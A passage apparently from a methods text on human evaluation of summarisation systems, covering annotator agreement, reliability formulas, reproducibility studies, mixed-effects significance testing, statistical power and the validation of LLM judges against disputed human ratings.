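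In the third dataset, six annotators scored questions written by four systems, with two annotators for each batch. One pair had a gamma of −1 on one criterion, and Amidei and colleagues note that ignoring the minus sign would raise the pair's average gamma to 0.72. The sign matters because when two people always put questions in opposite orders, averaging their scores does not show which question is better, even though each person's order can be predicted from the other's.

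Even a high positive correlation can hide opposite preferences between systems. In this invented example, two annotators rate summaries of three articles from 1 to 7:

| Annotator and system | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, system G | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| A, system H | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B, system G | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B, system H | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The two annotators' scores for the six summaries correlate at 0.83 because both rated the summaries of article 1 high and those of article 3 low. Yet annotator A prefers system G and annotator B prefers system H on every article. The systems' overall averages are tied, so a third annotator would decide the winner.

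Researchers can detect opposite preferences between annotators by comparing each annotator's average for each system, or by subtracting each annotator's average for the article before calculating the correlation. The second method changes the correlation from 0.83 to −1. Amidei and colleagues' argument is sound when annotators differ in strictness, but a correlation across all items isn't enough to show that they do.

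### What averaging removes

Averaging also reduces the effect of random errors. In Amidei's example, an annotator might answer no because she miscalculated Zappa's age. Another annotator is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same question, so her mistake has less effect on an average of several scores.

Suppose real differences between summaries account for 22% of the variance in single ratings, and independent errors account for the other 78%. Two annotators' ratings of the same summaries will then correlate at 0.22. If researchers average three ratings per summary, the real variance is still 0.22, but the error variance falls to 0.78 / 3 = 0.26. The reliability of the average is 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.26) = 0.46.

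In general, the average of k ratings that each have reliability r has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). This is the *Spearman-Brown formula*, used earlier for the six-statement Likert scale. With r = 0.22, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.74, and it takes 15 ratings to reach 0.8. Three annotators per summary are therefore too few to judge individual summaries when single ratings are this unreliable.

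System-level scores are more reliable because they also average over articles. Suppose one system is 0.3 points better than another on average, but the difference between their ratings on a single article varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the differences follow a bell curve, the worse system will score higher on about 42% of articles. Over 100 articles, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5 / √100 = 0.15, and the worse system will have the higher average about 2% of the time.

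These calculations depend on the errors being independent, but annotators may share a bias. Suppose half of the 22% comes from real coherence and half from a preference for long summaries that is unrelated to coherence. The formula still gives 0.74 for ten ratings, but even with unlimited annotators, the averages would correlate with real coherence at only √0.5 = 0.71. More ratings make the averages more repeatable but don't remove the bias.

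Errors are also correlated if the same few people rate everything. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, but individual annotators favour one or the other, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The average of three annotators will typically be off by 0.4 / √3 = 0.23 points, however many articles they read. With 60 annotators, the typical error is 0.05 points.

### An experiment with 60 annotators per task

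Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how much averaging helps with real summaries. For 100 random CNN/DailyMail articles, they used the reference summaries and summaries from four systems. The systems were BART, the strongest of the four at the time; the pointer-generator, a common baseline; ASR, which rewrites sentences it has selected from the article; and Seneca, which was designed to track who or what each sentence refers to.

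Annotators judged the summaries for either coherence or repetition. For each quality, annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7 in one study and ranked the five summaries of an article without ties in another. Steen and Markert did not test fluency because preliminary work suggested that most recent systems were too fluent to tell apart.

The researchers divided the articles into 20 blocks of five. Three native English speakers from Prolific judged all 25 summaries in a block, in random order, and nobody judged more than one block. Each study therefore had 60 annotators and 1,500 judgements. These were the average ratings, where higher is better, and the average ranks, where lower is better:

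| Source of summaries | Coherence rating | Coherence rank | Repetition rating | Repetition rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.25 | 1.73 | 5.85 | 2.88 |
| Pointer-generator | 4.81 | 2.68 | 5.63 | 2.92 |
| References | 4.33 | 3.31 | 6.14 | 2.41 |
| ASR | 4.17 | 3.17 | 4.88 | 3.51 |
| Seneca | 3.52 | 4.11 | 5.16 | 3.27 |

Steen and Markert measured agreement on individual summaries with ordinal alpha. For split-half reliability, they compared the five system-level scores from random halves that shared neither annotators nor articles, and averaged the correlations over 1,000 splits:

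| Task | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, ratings | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, ratings | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

All four alphas are far below Krippendorff's cut-off, but the system-level scores were almost the same in both halves. For coherence, ranking was more reliable than rating and gave better results for the same annotator time, but it was less reliable for repetition. Most repetition ratings were 7, so the summaries were about equally free of repetition and annotators had to rank them in an arbitrary order, which some complained was difficult.

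A split-half reliability of 0.96 is less surprising given that each half has about 150 coherence ratings per system. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and their errors are independent, the variance of a system's average is 1.5² / 150 = 0.015. The variance between the five systems' coherence scores is 0.43, so the expected correlation between halves is about 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.015) = 0.97, close to the actual figure.

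The result also depends on how much the systems differed. The highest and lowest average coherence ratings were 1.73 points apart. If the five averages had been spread a quarter as widely, the same calculation would give a split-half reliability of about 0.64. Current language models probably differ less in coherence than BART and Seneca did, so a new study may not reach Steen and Markert's 0.96.

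High reliability also doesn't guarantee the order of every pair. The references scored 4.33 for coherence and ASR scored 4.17. If a second study swapped those two scores and left the others unchanged, its results would still correlate with the first at 0.985. Ranking, unlike rating, did put ASR ahead of the references, though the difference wasn't statistically significant with either method. Researchers who have slightly improved an existing system are usually interested in a close pair like this, so a high correlation across all systems is little help to them.

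The 0.96 figure also applies to halves with about 30 annotators each. A study in which the same three people rate everything could have an equally low alpha but much less reliable system-level scores, because each annotator's preferences would affect a third of the ratings. Steen and Markert also resampled their own data and found that a fixed number of ratings matched the full results at least as well when each annotator rated separate articles.

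### Assessors who contradict themselves

Annotators can be inconsistent with themselves as well as with each other. Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, used data from an annual competition in which teams could enter two versions of the same system, and these sometimes produced identical summaries. One assessor scored all the summaries on a topic, usually with other summaries between the two copies, so the researchers could check whether the assessor gave both copies the same score.

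In 2011, each assessor had about 60 such pairs. Alpha between an assessor's own scores for the two copies ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability, and from 0.49 to 0.93 for responsiveness, a measure of how well a summary met the reader's stated need. Scores based on the Pyramid method were more consistent, at 0.87 to 0.98, but this range may overstate assessors' consistency because they can find different facts in the two copies and still arrive at similar totals.

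Owczarzak and colleagues then removed the topics scored by the least consistent assessors and ranked the systems again. When they removed the topics scored by the two least consistent assessors, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.99 for readability, 0.95 for responsiveness and 0.96 for the Pyramid scores. They concluded that the ranking was surprisingly stable.

Part of that stability is automatic, because both rankings use the scores of the remaining five assessors. If every score were noise and each of the seven assessors had handled the same number of topics, the systems' averages before and after removing two assessors would still have a correlation of about √(5/7) = 0.85. The actual correlations are higher, so the scores did contain real information about the systems. This comparison tests whether a few inconsistent assessors distorted the result, but it can't show whether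 seven new assessors would have produced the same ranking.

Inconsistency mattered more for individual summaries, where removing the two least consistent assessors raised the average correlation between ROUGE and readability scores from 0.58 to 0.63.

### Why so few evaluations can be repeated

In a split-half test, both halves of the ratings share the same instructions, website and recruitment method, so a stricter test is for another research group to repeat the whole evaluation with new annotators. ReproHum, a project of more than twenty research groups, set out to do this for published evaluations in natural language processing.

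Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how hard it was to find suitable experiments. They started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded those that had no new human evaluation, would have been too expensive, or needed specialists such as doctors. Summarisation was the most common task among the remaining 116 papers. Fewer than 5% contained enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

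The researchers then emailed authors from all 116 papers. Only 39% replied, and 20 authors supplied enough information to continue. Many of the others had changed jobs and no longer had the files. After several more rounds of questions, the researchers had complete details for 20 experiments from 15 papers. They selected six of these experiments and found flaws or errors in five, so they decided to correct and standardise the experiments before having two groups repeat each one.

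In a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) checked the 5% estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers. Only one of the 20 had made both the system outputs and the annotators' form or screen available. The number of annotators was clear for 14 of the 26 experiments in those papers.

The companion paper also reviewed earlier attempts to repeat human evaluations. No attempt reproduced the original ranking of the systems on every criterion, although the rankings did match on three individual criteria. An exact match is a strict standard, because one swap between two nearly equal systems counts as a failure. But most of the correlations between original and repeated scores were also weak or moderate, so swaps between nearly equal systems were not the only problem.

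Reporting remains incomplete. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large analysis of recent evaluations of long generated texts, notes that researchers fill in conference checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* recommends that researchers register their plans in advance, run more pilot studies and correct errors after publication.

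### What happened when researchers tried again

Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report a batch of ReproHum repetitions that followed an earlier batch in 2023. Partner groups repeated nine experiments, five of them twice. Each cell below gives the correlation between the original and repeated scores, followed by the number of pairs of systems that kept the same order:

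| What annotators judged | Systems | First repetition | Second repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 0.01; 12 of 21 | 0.99; 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 0.99; 3 of 3 | −0.43; 1 of 3 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 3 | 0.95; 3 of 3 | 0.99; 3 of 3 |
| Meaning preserved in paraphrases | 4 | 0.99; 6 of 6 | 0.99; 6 of 6 |
| Fluency of one system against four others | 5 | −0.36; 2 of 4 | 0.07; 2 of 4 |
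| Clarity of texts written from data | 6 | 0.78; 12 of 15 | |
| Repetitions in texts written from data | 6 | 0.99; 11 of 15 | |
| Ease of understanding medical texts | 4 | 0.98; 6 of 6 | |
| Social acceptability of statements about news | 3 | 0.58; 2 of 3 | |

Of 113 pairs, 87 (77%) kept their order, compared with roughly half expected by chance. Every pair kept its order in six of the 14 repetitions. This is much better than the earlier review suggested, but a reader who trusted every comparison in the original papers would still have been wrong about nearly one in four.

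The only summarisation experiment in the table used meeting summaries, and its two repetitions had very different results. Four annotators rated summaries of ten meetings for informativeness on a scale from 1 to 5. In the original study, human-written summaries averaged 4.70 and the best system averaged 3.52. In the first repetition, the human summaries averaged 2.40, lower than two of the systems. In the second, they averaged 4.60 and the best system 2.68.

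The second repetition therefore supports the original claim that people wrote better summaries and, for the most part, the ranking of the systems. It doesn't support the systems' scores, which were about 1.2 points lower on average. The first repetition supports almost nothing, since 12 of 21 pairs is close to chance. With four annotators and ten meetings, one or two unusual annotators could have caused much of the difference. Belz and Thomson also mention the quality of the repetition as a possible cause, and their figures can't separate the two.

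Scores also changed more than rankings in other experiments. The three systems that wrote scientific definitions originally averaged 3.71, 3.20 and 2.33 for fluency on a four-point scale. In the second repetition they averaged 3.02, 2.40 and 1.81, so every score was lower but the order was the same. This supports Amidei and colleagues' view that annotators can differ in strictness and still agree on which system is better.

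Two sets of annotations can correlate highly even when their counts differ widely. In texts that six systems generated from data, the original annotators found 79 and 41 repetitions for two systems, and at most one for each of the other four. New annotators found 156 and 84 for the same two systems, and 9 to 13 for each of the others. The correlation between the two sets of counts is 0.99 because two systems were so much worse than the rest, even though the counts roughly doubled and four of the 15 pairs of systems did not keep their order.

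In the experiment on one system's fluency, people saw two texts and said which was more fluent or that they were equal. The original annotators chose "equal" in 33% to 40% of cases, depending on the comparison. In the first repetition, carried out by Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser in *ReproHum #0927-03*, the figure was 19% to 23%. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its pool of annotators. The two repetitions had a correlation of 0.75 with each other, and agreed better than either did with the original. The original annotators may have been unusual, or their instructions may have encouraged ties.

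Scores were generally more repeatable when more annotators took part. Belz and Thomson measured how far original and repeated scores varied, as a percentage of their average. In the first repetition of each experiment, scores varied by 18% to 150% in the four experiments with two to four annotators. They varied by 3% to 10% in four of the five experiments with at least 40 annotators, and by 35% in the fifth. The experiments with few annotators also tended to have harder tasks, such as reading meeting summaries or counting errors, so the number of annotators may not be the only reason for the difference.

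Belz and Thomson suggest that researchers may learn more about the quality of an evaluation by testing whether its results can be reproduced than by measuring agreement. They did not compare each experiment's agreement with how well its results were reproduced, so their data don't settle this. But such a test can take little extra work. In the typical study of 100 articles, researchers could give 50 to one group of annotators and 50 to another, then report which pairs of systems both groups ranked in the same order.

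## Testing whether a reported gain is real

Few studies include a repeat evaluation, so readers usually have to judge a claimed gain from one set of ratings. Suppose a paper reports that a new system, B, averages 4.2 for coherence and an older one, A, averages 4.0. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and real differences between summaries account for 20% of their variance, so two annotators' ratings of the same summaries correlate at only 0.20. The gap of 0.2 may still be real despite this low agreement. How strongly the ratings support it depends mainly on how many articles and annotators the researchers used.

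### The gap in standard errors

The *standard error* of a gap is how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one study to the next. In an ordinary test at the 5% level, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because equal systems would produce a gap that large in only 5% of studies.

If each system has N summaries with K ratings each, the variance of its average is (0.2 + 0.8/K) / N. Extra ratings of the same summary reduce only the 0.8, while extra articles reduce both parts. For simplicity, the table treats the two systems' summaries as independent, so the variance of the gap is twice the variance of one average:

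| Design | Variance of the gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 articles, one rating each | 2 × (0.2 + 0.8) / 100 = 0.0200 | 0.141 | 1.4 |
| 100 articles, three ratings each | 2 × (0.2 + 0.8/3) / 100 = 0.0093 | 0.097 | 2.1 |
| 300 articles, one rating each | 2 × (0.2 + 0.8) / 300 = 0.0067 | 0.082 | 2.4 |

The last two designs both need 300 ratings per system. In a real study both systems summarise the same articles, so some of the articles' difficulty cancels out and the standard errors are a little smaller.

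### Annotators who favour different systems

These figures leave out annotators' preferences for one system or the other. Suppose annotators differ in how much they favour B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. About a quarter of them would then prefer A. An average over m annotators adds 0.3² / m to the variance of the gap:

| Annotators and articles | From summaries and ratings | From annotators | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
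|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 annotators, each scoring all 100 articles | 0.0093 | 0.09 / 3 = 0.0300 | 0.198 | 1.0 |
| 60 annotators sharing the same work | 0.0093 | 0.09 / 60 = 0.0015 | 0.104 | 1.9 |
| 60 annotators, 300 articles with one rating each | 0.0067 | 0.09 / 60 = 0.0015 | 0.090 | 2.2 |

More articles can't make up for too few annotators. If the three annotators read an unlimited number of articles, the 0.0093 variance term would disappear but the 0.0300 term would remain, so the gap would be at most 0.2 / √0.03 = 1.15 standard errors. Reaching 1.96 standard errors would take at least nine annotators, however many articles they read.

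Even that is optimistic, because researchers have to estimate the 0.3 from the annotators they have. With only three annotators, the estimate is so rough that the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 4.30 standard errors. Even with unlimited articles, a gap would then need to be about 0.75 points to be significant.

Three annotators can be enough if only their opinions matter, as when a newspaper wants a summariser for its own three editors and can ask all of them. Most papers claim that a system is better for readers in general, so their annotators are a sample of those readers.

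### How often ordinary tests find a false difference

Steen and Markert surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a summarisation system and compared it with others in a new human evaluation. In 32 of them the researchers reported no significance test, and in 32 they did not give the total number of annotators. Without that number, readers can't tell whether "three ratings per summary" came from three people in total or 300. The most common tests were the t-test and the analysis of variance, in nine papers each. Both assume independent judgements, an assumption that fails when one person scores many summaries.

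Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

To measure how often ordinary significance tests give false positives, Steen and Markert ran simulations based on their coherence and repetition ratings. They fitted a model to the ratings, set the differences between systems to zero, and kept those between annotators and between articles. Then they generated 2,000 artificial studies for each design, with 100 articles and three ratings per summary, and tested each study at the 5% level. Since the systems were equal, about 5% of the tests should have been significant.

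With three annotators, about 40% of the tests gave false positives. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%, rather than the intended 5%. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged a single article and the researchers averaged the three ratings of each summary, which would require 300 people.

The worked example gives similar figures. A researcher who ignores annotators' preferences would use a standard error of 0.097 when the true one is 0.198. If A and B were equally good, the gap would exceed 1.96 × 0.097 in about 34% of studies with three annotators, and in about 7% with 60. With three annotators, increasing the number of articles to 1,000 raises the rate of false differences to about 73%, because the supposed standard error shrinks to 0.031 while the true one barely changes.

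Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found the same problem in their own benchmark. Eight language models expressed the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three annotators fluent in Bangla rated every output from 1 to 5. When the researchers averaged the annotators' scores and compared the models sentence by sentence, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, but none did when they used the annotators as the unit of comparison. The overall F statistic, which should be near 1 if the models are equal, was 18.62 when they measured the differences between models against leftover noise and 0.59 when they measured them against the annotators' differing preferences.

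Sadab and Sakhawat also calculated how large a reliable study would have to be. They measured reliability as the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error in the systems' averages, which gives a coefficient from 0 to 1. Their study reached 0.34. To reach 0.8 with the same 290 sentences, they would need 27 annotators, and with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. They conclude that the original ranking was an artefact of the measurement. It would be fairer to call the ranking undecided, since a test with three annotators would miss all but very large differences.

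*Who and What?* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons between groups of annotators by reanalysing a dataset called POPQUORN. The original analysis accounted for differences between items but not between individual annotators, and four of five gender and race effects on the ratings were significant. When the researchers also accounted for differences between annotators, the estimated effects hardly changed, but their standard errors grew about three and a half times and none of the five was significant.

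### A model that includes the annotators

Steen and Markert recommend a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates differences between systems while allowing annotators and articles to vary. Their version for Likert ratings is an *ordered logit* model:

logit P(Y ≤ c) = μ_c − (Xβ + Z_a u_a + Z_d u_d)

- P(Y ≤ c) is the probability that a summary gets a rating of c or lower. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, unlike p itself.
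- μ_c is the threshold between c and the next point on the scale, estimated from the data.
- Xβ is the effect of the system. β holds one number for each system, measured relative to the reference summaries, and X picks out the system that wrote this summary.
- Z_a u_a is the effect of the annotator, which covers both general strictness and a leaning towards particular systems.
- Z_d u_d is the effect of the article, which may be hard for every system or suit one of them especially well.

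Suppose μ₄ is 0 on a five-point scale, so that an average annotator gives a reference summary 4 or lower half the time. If β is 0.5 for system B, the chance of 4 or lower falls to 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 38%. For an annotator who is generous by 0.4 and favours B by 0.3, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 and the chance falls to 23%. If the article is difficult and lowers the total by 0.6, to 0.6, the chance rises to 35%.

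β is a *fixed effect*, because the researchers want to know about these particular systems. The annotator and article terms are *random effects*. The model treats them as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide the curves are, which lets it allow for annotators and articles outside the study. A model that allows for strictness but not for preferences between systems would repeat the mistake of the ordinary tests, since strictness mostly cancels out when everyone scores both systems. A reader should therefore check which annotator effects a paper's model includes.

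Howcroft and Rieser's ordinal model is also of this kind, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal regression in human-computer interaction research.

Researchers who prefer a simpler test can average the ratings for A and B within each independent block, like the 20 in Steen and Markert's study, and subtract A's average from B's. The 20 differences share no annotators or articles, so an ordinary test on them is valid.

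One such test randomly reverses the sign of each block's gap many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With k blocks there are 2^k ways to set the signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / 2^k. Five blocks give 0.0625 at best, so a study needs at least six to reach the 5% level. Researchers have to plan the blocks before they collect ratings, because if crowd workers can choose how many summaries to score, their work will overlap and there may be no independent blocks to average.

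### One rating per summary

In a *crossed* design, several annotators score the same articles, while in a *nested* design, each annotator scores different articles. In both, an annotator can score every system's summary of an article. For the same number of ratings, the nested design is better for comparing systems. Three ratings on each of 100 articles and one rating on each of 300 both reduce the variance from random error to 0.8 / 300, but the variance from the summaries themselves is 0.2 / 100 in the crossed design and 0.2 / 300 in the nested one.

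This fits Steen and Markert's resampling results, which favoured giving each annotator separate articles. In their simulations, nested designs also had more *power*, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, especially when there were few ratings.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators and used them to simulate smaller studies. They measured how often every significant difference in one study appeared in the same direction when the study was repeated. For a fixed budget, they recommend collecting one rating per translation, having the same person rate all the systems' versions of a document, and dividing the work equally among raters. They warn that the right number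 of ratings may differ for other tasks.

In their data, pairs of English-German raters agreed more about the order of the systems on single documents than English-Chinese pairs did, with average rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.29. Over all the documents they shared, the English-German pairs agreed less, at 0.69 compared with 0.85. Choosing between the two groups by document-level agreement would therefore have favoured the one that agreed less about the systems overall.

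Other recent advice seems to conflict with this by favouring more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest adequate budgets almost always had more than ten ratings per item, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) gives similar advice.

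These researchers, however, were studying a different problem, in which a model's answers are compared with human labels, for example on whether a comment is toxic. They simulated such models. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, it takes many ratings of that comment to discover this. But estimating a system's average rating doesn't require an accurate score for each summary, because the errors average out over articles. Korn and Welty themselves say that adding items usually helps more than adding raters when only the majority label matters.

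Later work from the same group supports the warning about annotators. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings of toxic comments in which the same people had rated batches of 20. When the simulation preserved those batches, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures tested. They could preserve the batches only because the dataset identified each rater across items, which many public datasets do not.

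In a fully nested design, no summary has two ratings, so nobody can measure agreement. Having several annotators rate a small share of the summaries solves this. If 30 articles get three ratings per summary and another 210 get one, each system still has 300 ratings, and the gap in the example with 60 annotators falls only from 2.2 to 2.1 standard errors. The 30 articles, with two summaries each, provide enough repeated ratings to estimate agreement roughly and to reveal a confusing question.

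### The power of a typical study

By convention, researchers aim for at least 80% power, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. If the true gap is 0.2, none of the designs above reaches 80% power. The study with three annotators would detect the gap 17% of the time, even with the lenient threshold of 1.96. The studies with 60 annotators would detect it 48% of the time with 100 articles and 60% with 300. If each annotator reads five articles and each summary gets one rating, reaching 80% power would take about 480 articles and 96 annotators.

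In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined typical studies from one large 2019 conference. They collected 117 Likert-scale comparisons between a new model and its best competitor from 41 papers, and converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer, and 57% used three ratings per item. Card and colleagues could not find the total number of annotators for 28% of the experiments.

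They estimated power by simulation, which works for almost any design:

1. Choose the gap to detect, and estimate from earlier data how much items, annotators and annotators' preferences vary.
2. Generate an artificial study with those values.
3. Apply the test planned for the real study.
4. Repeat this many times (200 in their case) and count how often the test finds the gap.

Card and colleagues estimated variation from several large datasets. With the higher-variance estimates, typical of most of the datasets, three annotators and 100 items gave too little power unless the gap was at least 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Even with low variance, detecting a gap of 0.05, or 0.2 points on the five-point scale, required ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

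In those simulations, every annotator scored every item, so ten ratings per item also meant ten annotators. The results support using more people, but don't show that each summary needs ten ratings. Card and colleagues also estimated how far annotators leaned towards particular systems, and found standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. The 0.3 points assumed in the worked example correspond to 0.075 on that scale, which is within that range.

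Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. With a standard error of 0.198, an observed gap must be at least 0.39 to pass the threshold of 1.96. If the true gap is 0.2, any significant result in B's favour would be at least 1.9 times the true size. A surprisingly large gain from a very small study is therefore a reason for caution.

Even with precise questions, an evaluation can have too few articles to detect a real difference between systems. Liu and colleagues estimated power for their fact-by-fact scores, grouping pairs of systems by the difference in their ROUGE scores. With 50 to 100 articles, power reached 80% only for pairs more than five points apart. For pairs one or two points apart, it was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500.

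A stable ranking of systems can require many raters. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, rankings of five systems needed about 200 raters to correlate at 0.95 with the full results, and rankings of seven needed about 100. With 200 raters, adding sentences made the scores more precise but barely changed how stable the ranking was.

### Several criteria, several systems

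Comparing a new system with three others on four criteria takes 12 tests. If all the systems were equal and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Ratings on different criteria usually rise and fall together, which lowers that figure, but it would still be far above 5%.

Two corrections are common, and both use the *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equal. *Holm's method* keeps the chance of reporting any false difference at or below 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, accepting differences until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false differences among those reported. It finds the largest p-value that is no more than its rank times 0.05/m,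 then accepts that difference and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose B beats A on four criteria with p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Without correction, three are significant at the 0.05 level. With Holm's method, only the first is significant, because 0.020 is more than 0.05/3. With Benjamini-Hochberg, all three remain significant, because 0.030 is less than 3 × 0.05/4. Holm's method is better when each individual claim needs to be reliable, while Benjamini-Hochberg is better for finding differences to test further. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of answers to medical questions, combines a mixed-effects model with Benjamini-Hochberg correction for comparisons between versions of a question.

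Neither correction fixes a test that does not account for annotators. Holm's method reduced Sadab and Sakhawat's 19 significant differences to 13, and none of the 13 remained significant when they compared annotators instead of sentences.

Corrections also work only if researchers count every comparison they made. A group that rates four independent criteria and reports only the one with the clearest difference has a false-positive rate of about 19%, even though the paper contains a single test at the 5% level. The rate also rises, from 5% to about 14%, if the group tests after each fifth of the ratings and stops as soon as the gap is significant.

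Readers can rarely detect this from one paper. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that only 13% of text-generation papers in one survey stated their hypotheses, so readers often cannot know which comparison came first. Card and colleagues looked for signs of selective publication by checking whether smaller studies reported larger gains. They found a slight correlation in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

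### Gains that depend on who was asked

Annotators can disagree about which system is best even when the difference in average scores is statistically significant. In the emoji study, the best and worst systems were only 0.34 points apart, and removing one annotator changed the winner in two of three cases. Claude 3 Haiku ranked from first to last, depending on which annotator the researchers left out.

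Much of the disagreement was about length. One annotator gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference for more. Systems that produced more emojis therefore tended to win on average. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with the same number of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first. A paper about summaries could report the same two checks: the gap between the systems for each annotator, and the ranking with each annotator left out in turn.

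Which summariser people prefer can also depend on what the summaries are for. Shaib and colleagues found that 50 articles were enough to identify the preferred summariser on each of three news datasets, but that preferences changed with the question annotators were asked. On CNN/DailyMail, annotators preferred StableLM to FlanT5 in 54% of cases overall, but preferred FlanT5 in 53% when they imagined monitoring world events.

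That reversal could easily be chance. Even if all 300 votes from three annotators and 100 articles were independent, 54% would be only 1.4 standard errors from a tie. The much larger change between StableLM and GPT-4, when the question was about main details, is harder to attribute to chance. The test of 50 articles also resampled articles but not annotators, so it shows that the same one to three annotators would probably reach the same verdict on other articles, but not whether other annotators would.

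### Reading a claimed gain when kappa is 0.15

If a paper reports that system B beats system A by 4.2 to 4.0, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.15, a reader should distrust the scores of individual summaries. Whether to believe the gain depends on the rest of the study.

The gain is believable in a paper where 120 annotators each scored both systems on five articles, giving two ratings per summary across 300 articles. The researchers had named coherence as their main criterion in advance, and the two systems' summaries were equally long. With the variances used above, the standard error is √(2 × 0.6/300 + 0.09/120) = 0.069. The gap is 2.9 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.34. B is probably better on average for people like these annotators, though perhaps by very little.

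In the second paper, three annotators scored all the summaries of 100 articles, and their individual gaps in favour of B were 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The average of 0.2 may well be significant in an ordinary test on articles. But the three gaps have a standard deviation of 0.26, which gives a standard error of 0.15 and, with the threshold of 4.30, an interval from −0.46 to 0.86. B may be clearly better, or most readers may prefer A, so it would be as wrong to conclude that the systems are equal as to conclude that B is better. Twenty more annotators would help settle the question far more than another thousand articles.

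The third claim is unsupported, because three people scored A's summaries and three others scored B's. If annotators' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average scores of two such groups will typically differ by √(2 × 0.25/3) = 0.41 points even when the systems are identical, which is twice the reported gain. A kappa of 0.80 within each group would not make the comparison valid, since three strict people can agree closely with each other.

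## Checking automatic judges against disputed human ratings

Many researchers avoid the cost of a large human study by using an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of people. The judge reads the article, a summary and a definition of the criterion, and returns a score, usually from 1 to 5. To decide whether to trust it, researchers compare its scores with human ratings, which for summaries often come from *SummEval*. Disagreement among the human raters limits what researchers can learn about the judge, even if people score only a hundred summaries and the judge scores the next hundred thousand.

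### Noise in the human average

Researchers usually compare a judge with the average or majority vote of a few annotators. Random errors in that average lower the judge's correlation with it, an effect called *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human average)

The true correlation is the one researchers would find with unlimited annotators and no random variation in the judge's scores. In an earlier example, single ratings had a reliability of 0.22 and the average of three had a reliability of 0.46. If the judge's reliability is 0.9 and the true correlation is 0.8, the observed correlation with the three-rating average will be about 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.46) = 0.51. A perfect judge would reach √0.46 = 0.68.

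Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but they need to know the reliability of the human average, and a small study gives only a rough estimate. An observed correlation of 0.51 would imply a true correlation of 0.69 if that reliability were 0.60, but 0.98 if it were 0.30, so the judge could be mediocre or almost perfect.

The choice of target can also make a judge look better than people. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.40 with the averages that unlimited annotators would give. A typical annotator's ratings correlate with those averages at √0.22 = 0.47, so the judge is worse than a typical annotator. These are the correlations that researchers would observe:

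| Target | Judge | Another annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's ratings | 0.40 × 0.47 = 0.19 | 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.22 |
| Average of three annotators | 0.40 × 0.68 = 0.27 | 0.47 × 0.68 = 0.32 |

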